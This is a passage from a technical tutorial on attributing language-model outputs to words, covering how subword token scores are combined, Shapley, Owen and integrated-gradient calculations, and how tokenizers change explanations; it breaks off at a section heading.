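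In their other example, "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the subwords "Catal" (6.16) and "onia" (1.27) sum to 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 when treated as one part. The scores for the whole prompt add up to about 26.2 either way, so the other five words gain the 1.05 that "Catalonia" loses, about 0.2 each.

Hong and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their formulas suggest a reason. DePass keeps the attention weights fixed, so merging pieces early or late makes no difference in the attention layers. In the feed-forward layers, it divides the output of each neuron among the parts with a softmax. Part $m$ receives the fraction

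$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}},$$

where $a_m$ measures how strongly that part drives the neuron. A part with $a_m = 0$ still receives something, since $e^0 = 1$. If all eight tokens of the Catalonia prompt, including the start marker, had $a_m = 0$, the two pieces of "Catalonia" would get 2/8 of the neuron's output. As one part among seven, the word would get 1/7. When both pieces drive the neuron strongly, merging has the opposite effect, because $e^{a_1 + a_2}$ is then larger than $e^{a_1} + e^{a_2}$. This fits the pattern that some words lose and others gain.

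Two prompts are too few to show how large such differences usually are. Hong and colleagues ran their removal tests on subword tokens, so those tests don't show whether the word-level scores are more accurate. Ghosh, Eberle and colleagues, and Sarti and colleagues each used one rule, so their results don't show how much another rule would have changed them. Comparing the rules on one's own data takes almost no computing time, because they all start from the same token scores. If the top words differ between the sum and the maximum, the explanation should include the rule used and the piece scores for the words whose rank changed.

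### Output words of several tokens

The word that needs explaining may itself consist of several tokens. The model writes them one at a time, so the log-probability of a two-piece word is

$$\log p(t_1, t_2 \mid x) = \log p(t_1 \mid x) + \log p(t_2 \mid x, t_1).$$

With gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values, the score for a sum of outputs equals the sum of the scores for each output. Adding the scores for the log-probabilities of a word's two pieces therefore explains the log-probability of the whole word, provided the baseline stays the same. Adding scores for probabilities doesn't, because probabilities multiply. Explaining only the first piece takes less compute and works well if that piece nearly determines the rest. But if the pieces have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.92, so more than half of the total comes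 from the second piece. If several candidate words start with the same piece, explaining that piece also doesn't show why the model chose this word.

Sequence Salience computes scores for the whole output span that the user selects. Inseq merges the scores of output pieces first, then those of input pieces, each time keeping the score with the largest magnitude. If the input word and the output word have two pieces each, the result is one of the four original scores. Inseq multiplies the probabilities of output pieces, which is correct for a word's probability, and adds their entropies. But it also multiplies the differences between the probabilities of two candidates. If the preferred candidate's probability is 0.3 lower at both steps, the product is +0.09, which makes its probability appear higher.

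Switching Inseq to the sum can create another error. If a user chooses the sum for all scores, the code appears to apply it to the probabilities too. Two output pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would then appear as a word with a probability of 1.7. Merging the scores and the probabilities separately is safer.

A method that adds up scores over output pieces must also decide what to do with the score that an earlier output piece receives. After the model has written "Catal", the piece "onia" is almost certain, and its explanation will give most of the score to "Catal" instead of the prompt. Walker and Ewetz note that most existing methods discard this score and add up only the direct effects of the prompt. CAGE passes the score back to the prompt.

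Suppose the first output piece depends 75% on prompt word A and 25% on prompt word B. The second piece depends 10% on A, 10% on B and 80% on the first piece. Keeping only the direct effects gives A and B 10% each for the second piece. CAGE gives A $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.7$ and B $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.3$.

To get such percentages, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1 for each output unit. The resulting scores omit evidence against the output and aren't shares of its log-probability. Walker and Ewetz tested the method on sentences by removing the highest-scoring ones in turn and measuring how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than adding up direct effects in all 120 comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.001, when typical values were 0.15 to 0.5.

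They also tried leaving out the two adjustments, scaling and dropping negative scores, on 100 inputs. With scores from removing sentences on Qwen 3 8B, the area under the probability curve (lower is better) was 0.186 with both adjustments, 0.212 without the scaling, and 0.214 without either. On Qwen 3 14B it was 0.139, 0.183 and 0.180. Dropping negative scores made almost no difference on its own, so nearly all of the benefit came from the scaling. The paper concludes that relaxing either adjustment consistently makes the results worse, but with attention-based scores on the 8B model, leaving out the scaling gave a slightly better value (0.346 against 0.351).

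## Scoring a whole word as one unit

One can run the model again with a word's pieces treated as a single unit, all present or all absent, instead of applying a combining rule. A Shapley calculation on such units is called a merged game. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, trace the idea to a 2007 paper by Marichal and colleagues and note that several later papers proposed it again under other names.

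In the made-up sentiment model, merging "un" and "helpful" leaves four of the table's eight rows.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| unhelpful | −2 |
| not unhelpful | 1 |

Two units can be added in only two orders. "Unhelpful" adds −2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is the average, −0.5. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. The two values sum to 1, the total that the words add together in either order.

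The pieces' Shapley values were 0 and 0.5, which sum to +0.5 for "unhelpful". Summing the pieces and scoring the whole word give opposite signs, even though both use the same model, output and baseline.

The merged and summed scores differ because they are based on different texts. The merged game uses only texts made of words that the writer wrote. The piece scores also depend on the model's outputs for "helpful" (2) and "not helpful" (−1), and the writer never used the word "helpful". If the model's output for "helpful" alone were 5 instead of 2, the summed score for "unhelpful" would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the score for "not" would fall from 0.5 to 0, while the merged scores would stay the same.

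Removing text gives three more numbers for the same word.

| Calculation | "unhelpful" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pieces' Shapley values | 0.5 | average effect of adding each piece, over all orders of the three tokens, totalled |
| Merged game | −0.5 | average effect of adding the whole word, before and after "not" |
| Remove each piece in turn, add the effects | 3 | total of two separate edits |
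| Remove the whole word | 1 | what the phrase loses without the word |
| Keep only the word | −2 | what the word does alone |

The 3 is the sum of the leave-one-out scores, 2 for "un" and 1 for "helpful". No single edit has an effect of 3, because each removal leaves the other piece in place. Removing both pieces leaves "not", which scores 0, so the effect of removing the whole word is 1.

The merged score of −0.5 is the average of the last two rows, 1 and −2. The two separate numbers are more useful for explaining why the phrase came out as mild praise, because they show that the word is a complaint on its own (−2) but raises the score after "not" (1). In a longer text, the merged game averages over many more contexts, too many to list in practice.

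### When the two Shapley scores agree

Dividends show where the gap comes from. The dividend of a set of tokens is the effect of having them all present, minus the dividends of its smaller subsets. In the sentiment model, the dividends are 2 for "helpful", −4 for "un" with "helpful", −3 for "not" with "helpful", and 6 for all three tokens together. Every other set has a dividend of 0, so these four sum to the model's output of 1.

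When tokens arrive one by one, a dividend appears at the moment its last member arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value gives each an equal share. Take a dividend that needs $k$ pieces of a word and $m$ other units. If one scores the pieces separately and adds up the results, the word gets

$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

of the dividend, because $k$ of the $k+m$ members belong to it. In the merged game the word arrives all at once, as one of $1+m$ units, and gets

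$$\frac{1}{1+m}.$$

Kępczyński and Skibski prove both formulas in a different notation. The shares are equal when $k(1+m) = k+m$, which simplifies to $m(k-1) = 0$. This happens when the dividend involves only one piece of the word ($k=1$) or nothing outside the word ($m=0$).

Applied to "unhelpful", the formulas give these contributions:

| Tokens that share the dividend | Dividend | $k$ | $m$ | Summed pieces | Merged word |
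|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| un, helpful | −4 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| not, helpful | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| not, un, helpful | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The whole gap comes from the last dividend, which needs both pieces and "not".

The gap can be much larger for words with more pieces. If a dividend depends on all four pieces of a word and 20 other units, summing the pieces' scores gives the word 4/24 of the dividend, about 17%, while merging the pieces gives it 1/21, about 5%. Summing gives a word of $k$ pieces almost $k$ times the merged share when the dividend depends on many other units.

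Economists call this effect the Harsanyi paradox, in which players who join to bargain as one can end up with less. *Disjointly and Jointly Productive Players and the Shapley Value* (Besner, 2021) reports one explanation, that the players trade several "rights to talk" for one. Besner also proves that the paradox disappears when the merging players share no dividend with each other, which is the case $k=1$.

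If the dividend is negative, the word's summed score is lower than its score in the merged game. This happens when the pieces are redundant. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) gives an example with three features, where the first two can replace each other. In a text version, a model outputs 1 if it reads "allergic" and at least one of the two pieces of a drug's name, and 0 otherwise. "Allergic" gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each piece of the name gets 1/6, so the name's summed score is 1/3. In the merged game, the name and "allergic" get 1/2 each. Fulop considers the equal split truer to how such a model works, and it is the natural one for a reader who thinks of the drug as one thing.

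Merging also changes the scores of words that were already single tokens. The score of "not" rises from 0.5 to 1.5 because it gets 1/2 of the dividend of 6 when it shares with one word, but only 1/3 when it shares with two pieces. An explanation of a full sentence usually merges every split word at once. If the $m$ other tokens belong to $g$ other words, the merged share is $1/(1+g)$, and the two calculations give the same share of that dividend when $m = kg$. For example, if two words have two pieces each, each word gets half of their joint dividend either way.

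The Banzhaf value, another value from game theory, handles some merges better. It averages a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens with equal weight. For the sentiment model it gives "un" −0.5 and "helpful" 0, which add up to the merged score. But it gives "not" 0, so the three scores sum to −0.5 instead of 1. The pieces' scores also match the merged score only for words of two pieces. For a word of three pieces, the summed scores include only 3/4 of the merged word's share of any dividend that needs all three.

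### What simulations show about the gap

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, compare the two routes for groups of ordinary data features. They prove that the routes agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. No dividend then crosses a group boundary, so $m$ is always 0. They say that these conditions rarely hold in practice. The conditions can hardly hold for a sentence, because a word's effect usually depends on the words around it.

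Their simulations use ten normally distributed features in three or five groups, and they measure the average absolute difference between the two kinds of group score. In a linear model, the difference grew as the features became more correlated. This happens because their calculation replaces an absent feature with values predicted from the present ones, so the features interact in the calculation even if they don't interact in the model. A method that deletes tokens or replaces them with a fixed placeholder makes no such prediction, so correlation between words does not increase the difference in this way.

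Adding products of two features from different groups to the linear model made no visible difference. This agrees with the formula, since both routes split each product equally between the two groups. In a nonlinear model with terms such as $ab^2$, however, Jullum and colleagues found a large difference even for independent features. The formula predicts no difference there either, because each term still involves only one feature per group. The most likely explanation is sampling error, since they estimated each expected value from 1,000 random draws and terms of this kind vary a lot from draw to draw.

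### Removing a group from every context

The merged game measures the effect of adding a word to a text. Kępczyński and Skibski propose the Union Shapley value, which measures the effect of removing a group. It averages how much the output drops when the group's members leave each set $T$ of tokens, with weights that depend on the size of $T$. The group gets $1/(k+m)$ of each dividend that involves any of its members, regardless of how many, because losing one member already removes the whole dividend.

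They illustrate the difference with four players. A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Summing and merging both give a score of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C. But removing A and C stops all production, while removing A and B stops only half of it. The Union Shapley value is 1 for A and C and 1/2 for A and B.

This score is useful for finding which of several phrases the output depends on most, but it cannot divide the output among them. The pairs A–B and C–D get 1/2 each, although together they produce 2. For "unhelpful", the Union Shapley value is 0.5, the same as the summed score, but only because the shares that "un" and "helpful" have in common cancel ($-4/2 + 6/3 = 0$). Kępczyński and Skibski present only theory and leave tests on real models to future work.

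### Why integrated gradients have no such gap

On the straight path of integrated gradients, all embeddings move at the same pace. To treat a word as one feature, imagine a dial $w$ that controls all of its embeddings together, with the baseline at 0 and the real values at 1. Let $W$ be the set of all the numbers in those embeddings. By the chain rule, turning the dial changes the output at a rate equal to the sum, over the numbers in $W$, of each gradient times the distance that number has to travel. Averaging this rate along the path gives the word's score:

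$$\mathrm{IG}_W = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \in W} (x_i - x'_i)\, g_i(t)\,dt = \sum_{i \in W} \mathrm{IG}_i.$$

If each word has one dial instead of one per piece, and all dials turn together, the embeddings pass through the same points as before, so the gradients $g_i(t)$ are the same too. The word's score is therefore the sum of its pieces' scores, and the scores of the other words don't change. The Shapley gap arose because $k$ separate pieces arrive one at a time, while a merged word arrives all at once. It doesn't arise on the straight line, where all the pieces move together.

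The sentiment model can show this with numbers if it also accepts partly present tokens. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the amounts of "not", "un" and "helpful", each between 0 and 1, and let the output be

$$f(a,b,c) = 2c - 4bc - 3ac + 6abc.$$

With amounts of 0 or 1, this reproduces the original table. Integrated gradients from all zeros give "not" 0.5, "un" 0 and "helpful" 0.5. Replacing $b$ and $c$ with a single variable $w$ makes the output $2w - 4w^2 - 3aw + 6aw^2$. Its slope with respect to $w$ at the point $a = w = t$ is $2 - 11t + 12t^2$, which averages 0.5 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. "Unhelpful" therefore gets 0.5, the same as the sum of the scores for "un" and "helpful".

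Integrated gradients give the same score whether the pieces are scored separately and summed or the word is scored as one unit, but that score is the summed Shapley score, not the merged one. Their path runs through points where the word is half present, and there the term $-4w^2$ has reached only a quarter of its full size. The merged game compares only $w=0$ with $w=1$. Measuring the effect of the whole word's presence or absence therefore still requires removing it.

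The equality has limits:

- The tokenizer must stay the same. A different split of the word gives the model different embeddings, and so a different function to explain.
- Both calculations need the same baseline. Comparing a word against a placeholder with pieces against zero vectors breaks the match.
- The path must not depend on the grouping. Sarpong and Commey list variants that replace the straight line with an adaptive path. If such a method decides which unit to move next, merging pieces can change its route.

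A word's score still equals the sum of its pieces' scores when the integral is approximated with a limited number of steps, as long as both calculations use the same steps. The scores may then add up to slightly more or less than the total $f(x) - f(x')$, but the error is the same whether the word is scored as one unit or in pieces.

Economists have long known the same calculation as Aumann-Shapley pricing, a method for sharing the cost of a joint service. According to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), it was first used to set telephone billing rates at Cornell University. A theorem in Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, is close to the result about words. Each agent orders a whole number of units, every unit counts as a separate player in a Shapley calculation, and each agent pays the total charged to its units. Sprumont proves that this is the only method that satisfies two standard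 axioms and a third called No Merging or Splitting, under which agents never gain by combining or dividing their orders. The theorem concerns indivisible units, so it does not strictly cover embeddings, which move continuously. But the reason is similar, since combining two orders doesn't change the units, just as using one dial for a word doesn't change the path of its embeddings.

### The Owen value: piece scores that fit the word score

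A merged game gives no scores for the pieces, but the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, does. Fulop defines it as a token's average effect over only the orders that keep each group's members together. For "not unhelpful", this rules out the two orders in which "not" comes between "un" and "helpful", leaving four.

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "un" adds | "helpful" adds |
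|---|---|---|---|
| not, un, helpful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not, helpful, un | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| un, helpful, not | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| helpful, un, not | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The values for "un" and "helpful" sum to −0.5, the merged score of the word, and "not" keeps its merged score of 1.5. This works for any text because every permitted order adds the pieces of a word one right after another, so together they contribute exactly what the whole word would. In this example, "un" and "helpful" together contribute 1 in the first two orders and −2 in the last two.

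This division assigns all of the word's negative score to "un". The value for "helpful" is zero because its four contributions (1, −1, −2 and 2) cancel out, not because it had no effect. The split still depends on how the model responds to fragments. If the model scored "helpful" alone at 5, the Owen values would be −1.25 for "un" and 0.75 for "helpful", but they would still sum to −0.5.

SHAP's PartitionExplainer applies a related idea to groups nested inside other groups.

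### Cost and choice

Merging makes exact calculation much cheaper. The sentence about Sylvain, for example, has 17 tokens in 13 units, leaving out the two markers.

| Calculation | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Remove one unit at a time | 14 |
| Remove one token at a time | 18 |
| Exact merged game | 8,192 |
| Exact Owen values | 73,728 |
| Exact token Shapley values, then sum | 131,072 |

Computing the Owen value takes a model run for every subset of a word's pieces combined with every subset of the other words. The four pieces of "Sylvain" account for most of these runs. Breaking down "Hugging" alone takes only 16,384 runs. If a text has only one split word, the Owen value takes as many runs as the token Shapley values. The compute needed for integrated gradients does not depend on the number of units, but the method requires access to the model's gradients.

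The reduction in computation grows quickly with the number of features. Jullum and colleagues calculate that putting 50 features into five groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. In their car insurance example, they put 23 facts about a driver into three groups (personal information, track record and car), which leaves eight subsets instead of more than eight million. They also suggest grouping the columns that encode a single category, such as a job type. Like the pieces of a word, these columns exist only because the model needs its input in a certain form.

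The merged game fits questions about words as readers see them, and it never runs the model on half a word. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up separate scores, since the sums are not proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. This goes too far for text, where token scores often exist already and adding them takes almost no extra computation. Summed scores also stay the same when other tokens are regrouped. "Not" keeps its 0.5 when "un" and "helpful" become one unit, but in the merged game its score rises to 1.5. In a tool where users switch between words and phrases, the merged game could therefore change a word's score when the user regroups a different part of the text.

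The Owen value justifies its extra model runs when someone needs both a word score and a breakdown of that score by piece, for example to find out whether a prefix is responsible. Deciding whether to delete or replace a word doesn't require Shapley values. In the sentiment model, deleting "unhelpful" lowers the score by 1, and neither +0.5 nor −0.5 predicts that drop.

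## How the tokenizer changes the explanation

Word scores make it possible to compare explanations from two models that split the same words differently. If the scores disagree, the models may have used different evidence, but the different tokenizers can also cause the disagreement. A different split gives the model different embeddings, so its output can change. It also changes which pieces receive scores and how many model runs a reliable estimate takes.

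### Different splits, different outputs

Chinese is a good test of whether token boundaries affect what a model treats as meaning. Most Chinese characters contain a component, the semantic radical, that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, share the radical for grass. UTF-8, the standard encoding of text as bytes, orders characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often start with the same bytes. When a tokenizer splits these characters into several tokens, they often share a first token too. A shared first token is a useful but unreliable clue to a shared radical.

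Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested how far GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rely on this clue by asking them whether two characters contain the same radical. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, 骆 (camel) shares its first token with 骶 (tailbone), which has a different radical, but not with 驸 (extra horse), which has the same one. GPT-4o and Llama answered "yes" more often to pairs like camel and tailbone than to pairs like camel and extra horse. After allowing for the actual radicals and for similarity of meaning, a shared first token raised the probability of "yes" by 0.22 for GPT-4, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Llama. These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because GPT-4o and Llama split mostly rare characters, so their test pairs were rarer.

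The effect persisted when the question did not mention radicals. When the models rated how similar two characters were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, sharing a first token raised the rating by 0.59 points for GPT-4, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama. Haslett also gave the models five words and asked which was unlike the others. The French verbs "portons", "sortons", "perdons", "nichons" and "entrons" all end in "-ons", but GPT-4's tokenizer ends the last one with the token "rons". Across 12 European languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the odd token 34% of the time and Llama 26%, compared with 20% by chance. For Llama, the effect was not significant in five of the languages.

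Longer tokens don't solve the problem. For pairs of characters with the same radical, GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 when each character was three single-byte tokens, but only 0.22 when each was one token, although the one-token characters are more common. The three-token pairs had an advantage because characters with the same radical nearly always share their first byte, which is its own token here.

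Shared tokens carry some real information about meaning. Haslett and Cai, in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, split tens of thousands of words from each of 41 languages and found that words sharing tokens are closer in meaning than chance or length would predict. But Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 overrate the similarity of such words in 17 languages. A large attribution score for a subword may therefore reflect its association with other words that contain it.

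### One text, several splits

Haslett's experiments compare different characters or words. A more direct test gives one model the same text split into tokens in several ways. The vocabulary usually allows many splits. For example, it may contain " cat" as one token, but also " c" and "at". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, replaced the standard split of English prompts with either a random finer split or single characters on 20 benchmarks. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of their original performance the models kept on average.

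| Study | Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |

The benchmarks differ, so the two Llama rows are only roughly comparable. Still, Llama lost about twice as much in the multilingual test. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that a different split does more harm in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces.

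All of these models had been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Zheng and colleagues found that models without it did far worse. Given a prompt split into single characters, the untuned models wrote garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". They argue that both kinds of model understand the text but treat the odd split as misspelling, and that an untuned model continues in the same style. So when a method removes one piece of a word and leaves the rest, part of the effect it measures on an untuned model may be a reaction to apparent misspelling.

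A different split also changes the model's internal state. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared OLMo-2-7B's vectors at the last token of programming prompts under the standard split and under random ones. During training, the vectors became more similar in every layer except the last, where the average shift grew. The last layer feeds directly into the output, so the total that an attribution divides among the words can change even though the text stays the same. With some alternative splits, the model also solved problems that it failed with the standard one.

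How a tokenizer splits numbers can greatly affect a model's arithmetic. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining. With the left grouping, the value of a piece depends on how many digits follow it. "100" stands for a million in 1000000 but for a hundred thousand in 100000. We can therefore infer little about "100" in one number from its attribution score in another.

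### How the split affects word ranks

Even if two models behave identically, their tokenizers can put the words in a different order. Take 茶茎吧, a short answer meaning roughly "tea stems, I suppose", in which the last character only softens the statement. According to Haslett's list of token ids, GPT-4 uses two tokens for each character. Llama 3 and GPT-4o use two for "stem" but one each for the others. A byte-level model, which reads raw bytes instead of tokens from a learned vocabulary, uses three for each. (This assumes that the tokenizers split the characters here as they do separately.)

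Two simple hypothetical models react only to whole characters, so a character with a missing piece has no effect. In the first, "tea" adds 0.8 to the output and "stem" independently adds 1. In the second, "tea" alone adds 0.1, and "tea" and "stem" together add another 1. The table gives the tokens' Shapley values, combined by sum or by mean, with "tea" before "stem" in each cell.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Separate, sum | Separate, mean | Joint, sum | Joint, mean |
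|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2, 2 | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.25 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 1, 2 | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.43, 0.67 | 0.43, 0.33 |
| Bytes | 3, 3 | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.27, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.17 |

With separate effects, the sum always ranks "stem" first, but the mean ranks "tea" first for Llama 3, because Llama 3 splits "stem" into two tokens and the mean halves its score. With a joint effect, the mean always ranks "tea" first, but the sum changes the order for Llama 3. The tokens share the joint effect of 1 equally, so "stem", with two of Llama 3's three tokens, gets two thirds of it.

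Neither rule works in both cases. The merged game, which adds or removes whole words, gives 0.8 and 1 for the separate effects and 0.6 and 0.5 for the joint effect, whichever tokenizer the model uses.

In a real prompt, a word's rank can stay the same until the word is split into many pieces. In the prompt about Catalonia from Hong and colleagues, the name ranks second whether the scores of its two pieces are summed (7.43) or averaged (3.7). If a tokenizer split the name into five pieces with the same total, the mean would fall to 1.5 and "belongs", at 1.75, would rank above it.

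Words often break into that many pieces outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi report that Qwen's tokenizer splits Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and six other languages almost into single characters. In Tamil, the choice between sum and mean would therefore affect nearly every word, not just rare names and technical terms. Capital letters can also change the number of pieces within a single language. GPT-4 splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings" but "ENCODINGS" into "EN", "COD" and "INGS", so taking the mean divides the word's total by three in an all-caps heading and by two in the text below it.

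In Chinese, some words have no tokens of their own. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. A larger Chinese vocabulary does not necessarily lower this rate. Llama 3 has 4,301 Chinese tokens and Hunyuan has 45,131, but their rates are 24.5% and 24.9%.

Byte-level models avoid tokens that cross word boundaries, and the same text always has the same units. But a byte is rarely a meaningful unit, and a word's mean score over its bytes depends on spelling and script. The mean divides the total for a seven-letter English word by seven, and usually divides the total for a one-character Chinese word by three. For these models, it is better to sum the byte scores or score whole words directly.

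### Finer splits need more model runs

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask how many model runs methods such as KernelSHAP and LIME need to estimate scores from a sample of subsets of units. They treat the explanation as a message, and each run with some units removed as one use of a noisy channel that carries a little of that message.

Suppose that $k$ of the $d$ units in a text matter and the goal is to find out which. The number of possible answers is $\binom{d}{k}$, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits of information, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. If a single run can supply at most $C$ bits, the number of runs $T$ must satisfy roughly

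$$T > \frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k} \approx \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k},$$

where the approximation holds when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Scoring all the units to a given precision is harder, and the number of runs then grows at least in proportion to $d$.

Suppose that only the company name, "Hugging Face", matters in the sentence about Sylvain. Finding it means picking 2 of 13 word-level units, 3 of 17 tokens or 12 of 58 bytes, which takes about 6.3, 9.4 and 39.7 bits of information respectively. If each run gave the same amount of information, the search would need about 50% more runs with tokens than with words, and over six times as many with bytes as with words.

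Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the runs can't supply enough information, the probability that any method picks the wrong set approaches 1 as the problem grows. They prove the converse, that enough information makes success possible, for a linear model with random noise and an ideal method that checks every possible set. They also show that for a fixed number of runs, reliable recovery is impossible above some $d$. Applying this limit to finer splits requires assuming that the information per run stays about constant as $d$ grows.

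The experiments use simulated data. With 12 units of which 2 matter, the ideal method succeeded near the predicted number of runs. The regression behind LIME needed more runs, and the kind of regression behind KernelSHAP needed the most. In another test, a made-up model summed the brightness of an astronaut's face in a photograph and added noise, and the explainer had 300 runs to find the face. The explanations were accurate when the explainer divided the photograph into far fewer than 150 regions, and they broke down as the number of regions approached 300.

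Karakaya and Ercetin suggest, only by analogy, that very fine tokens could make TokenSHAP explanations of text unrecoverable, and they leave testing this to future work. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP as scoring a token by how much the similarity of the model's response changes, on average, when the token is included.

The impossibility result may also not carry over to language models. A logit usually has no random noise, so running the same input twice gives the same number. The proof can still treat departures from a linear model as noise, but Karakaya and Ercetin themselves call this a worst case. That assumption gives a lower bound on the information in each run, whereas proving that recovery is impossible requires an upper bound. The pieces of a word are also not separate unknowns, so an explainer that removes whole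 words has to search only among the 13 units, however the tokenizer splits them.

Suppose one model splits a text into 40 tokens and another into 120, and each explanation is computed from 500 runs. The second model's scores will probably be noisier, so low agreement between the two explanations may partly be due to that noise. Using the same words as units for both models removes the difference in the number of units.

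### Experiments that compare the explanations themselves

There is little direct evidence on how tokenizers affect attributions. The retokenization experiments measured answers and internal states, not attribution scores. The closest test, *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), compared older BERT and RoBERTa models trained on one language with those trained on many. It measured how faithful their explanations were, meaning how well the highest-scoring tokens matched what the model relied on.

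The gap in explanation faithfulness between multilingual and monolingual models correlated strongly with the gap in how aggressively their tokenizers split words. Larger multilingual models also had less faithful explanations relative to their monolingual counterparts. Further experiments suggested that the tokenizers, rather than differences in how the models process meaning, explained the gap in faithfulness. But the models differed in their training data as well as their tokenizers, and the study covered only languages for which a monolingual model existed.

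A cleaner experiment would give one current model the same text split in several ways, compute word scores for each split and measure how much the word rankings change. The alternative splits would be unfamiliar to most models, which could exaggerate the differences, so models trained with BPE-dropout, which randomly varies the split during training, would be a useful control. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) found that in ordinary BPE text, frequent letter sequences rarely appear as separate tokens because they are usually part of longer ones. A removal method that leaves a fragment of a word behind can therefore produce input the model has rarely seen.

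### Comparing two models

The following steps reduce the tokenizer's influence on a comparison.

1. Use exactly the same text and an output that means the same for both models, such as the difference in log-probability between the answers "yes" and "no". If an answer has several tokens, add their log-probabilities.
2. Map each model's tokens to character positions in the text. Keep each model's chat template in a separate unit.
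3. Define one list of words for both models. If a token in either model covers parts of two words, merge those words for both. Qwen3's single token for "am a", for example, makes those two words one unit for the other model too.
4. Score the words with the same method and the same kind of baseline. Summing is a good default for additive token scores. With a removal method, remove whole words and use the same number of runs for both models.
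5. Compare ranks, since one model's logits may be on a larger scale than the other's. Use many texts. In a three-word text, swapping two neighbouring words lowers Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second combining rule, such as the mean. If the models agree under one rule and disagree under the other, as GPT-4 and Llama 3 do in the example of the tea stems, the disagreement may come from the tokenizers. Scoring whole words by removal can settle the question for the words involved.

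Agreement under both rules does not rule out a tokenizer effect, because both rules start from the same token scores. An extra check is to give each model a few alternative splits of the text and measure how much its word ranks change. If they change as much as the ranks differ between the models, the comparison can't distinguish the models. A model that handles unusual splits badly may fail this check even when the difference between the models is real.

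## Scoring a phrase by decomposition or by sampling its context

Suppose a sentiment model classifies the review "The food was not very good" as negative, and we want to know how it treated the phrase "not very good". Adding up the phrase's additive token scores gives a fair share of the output, but the sum doesn't show that the model reversed the positive meaning of "good". Leave-one-out scores can even be misleading here. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei et al., 2019) gives the example of "not interesting", where removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the word gets a negative score even though it is positive almost everywhere else.

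The reversal is visible only if the phrase has its own score. If "very good" scores 2, "not" scores −0.5 and "not very good" scores −2, combining the two parts adds −3.5 to the sum of their scores. This comparison requires that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores, and that each score describes the phrase and not the words around it. One way to score a phrase is to keep or remove it as a unit, but the model then runs on incomplete text. Decomposition and sampling both try to avoid this. Decomposition runs the model on the full text and tracks the phrase's contribution inside it, while sampling varies the words around the phrase.

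### Contextual decomposition in an LSTM

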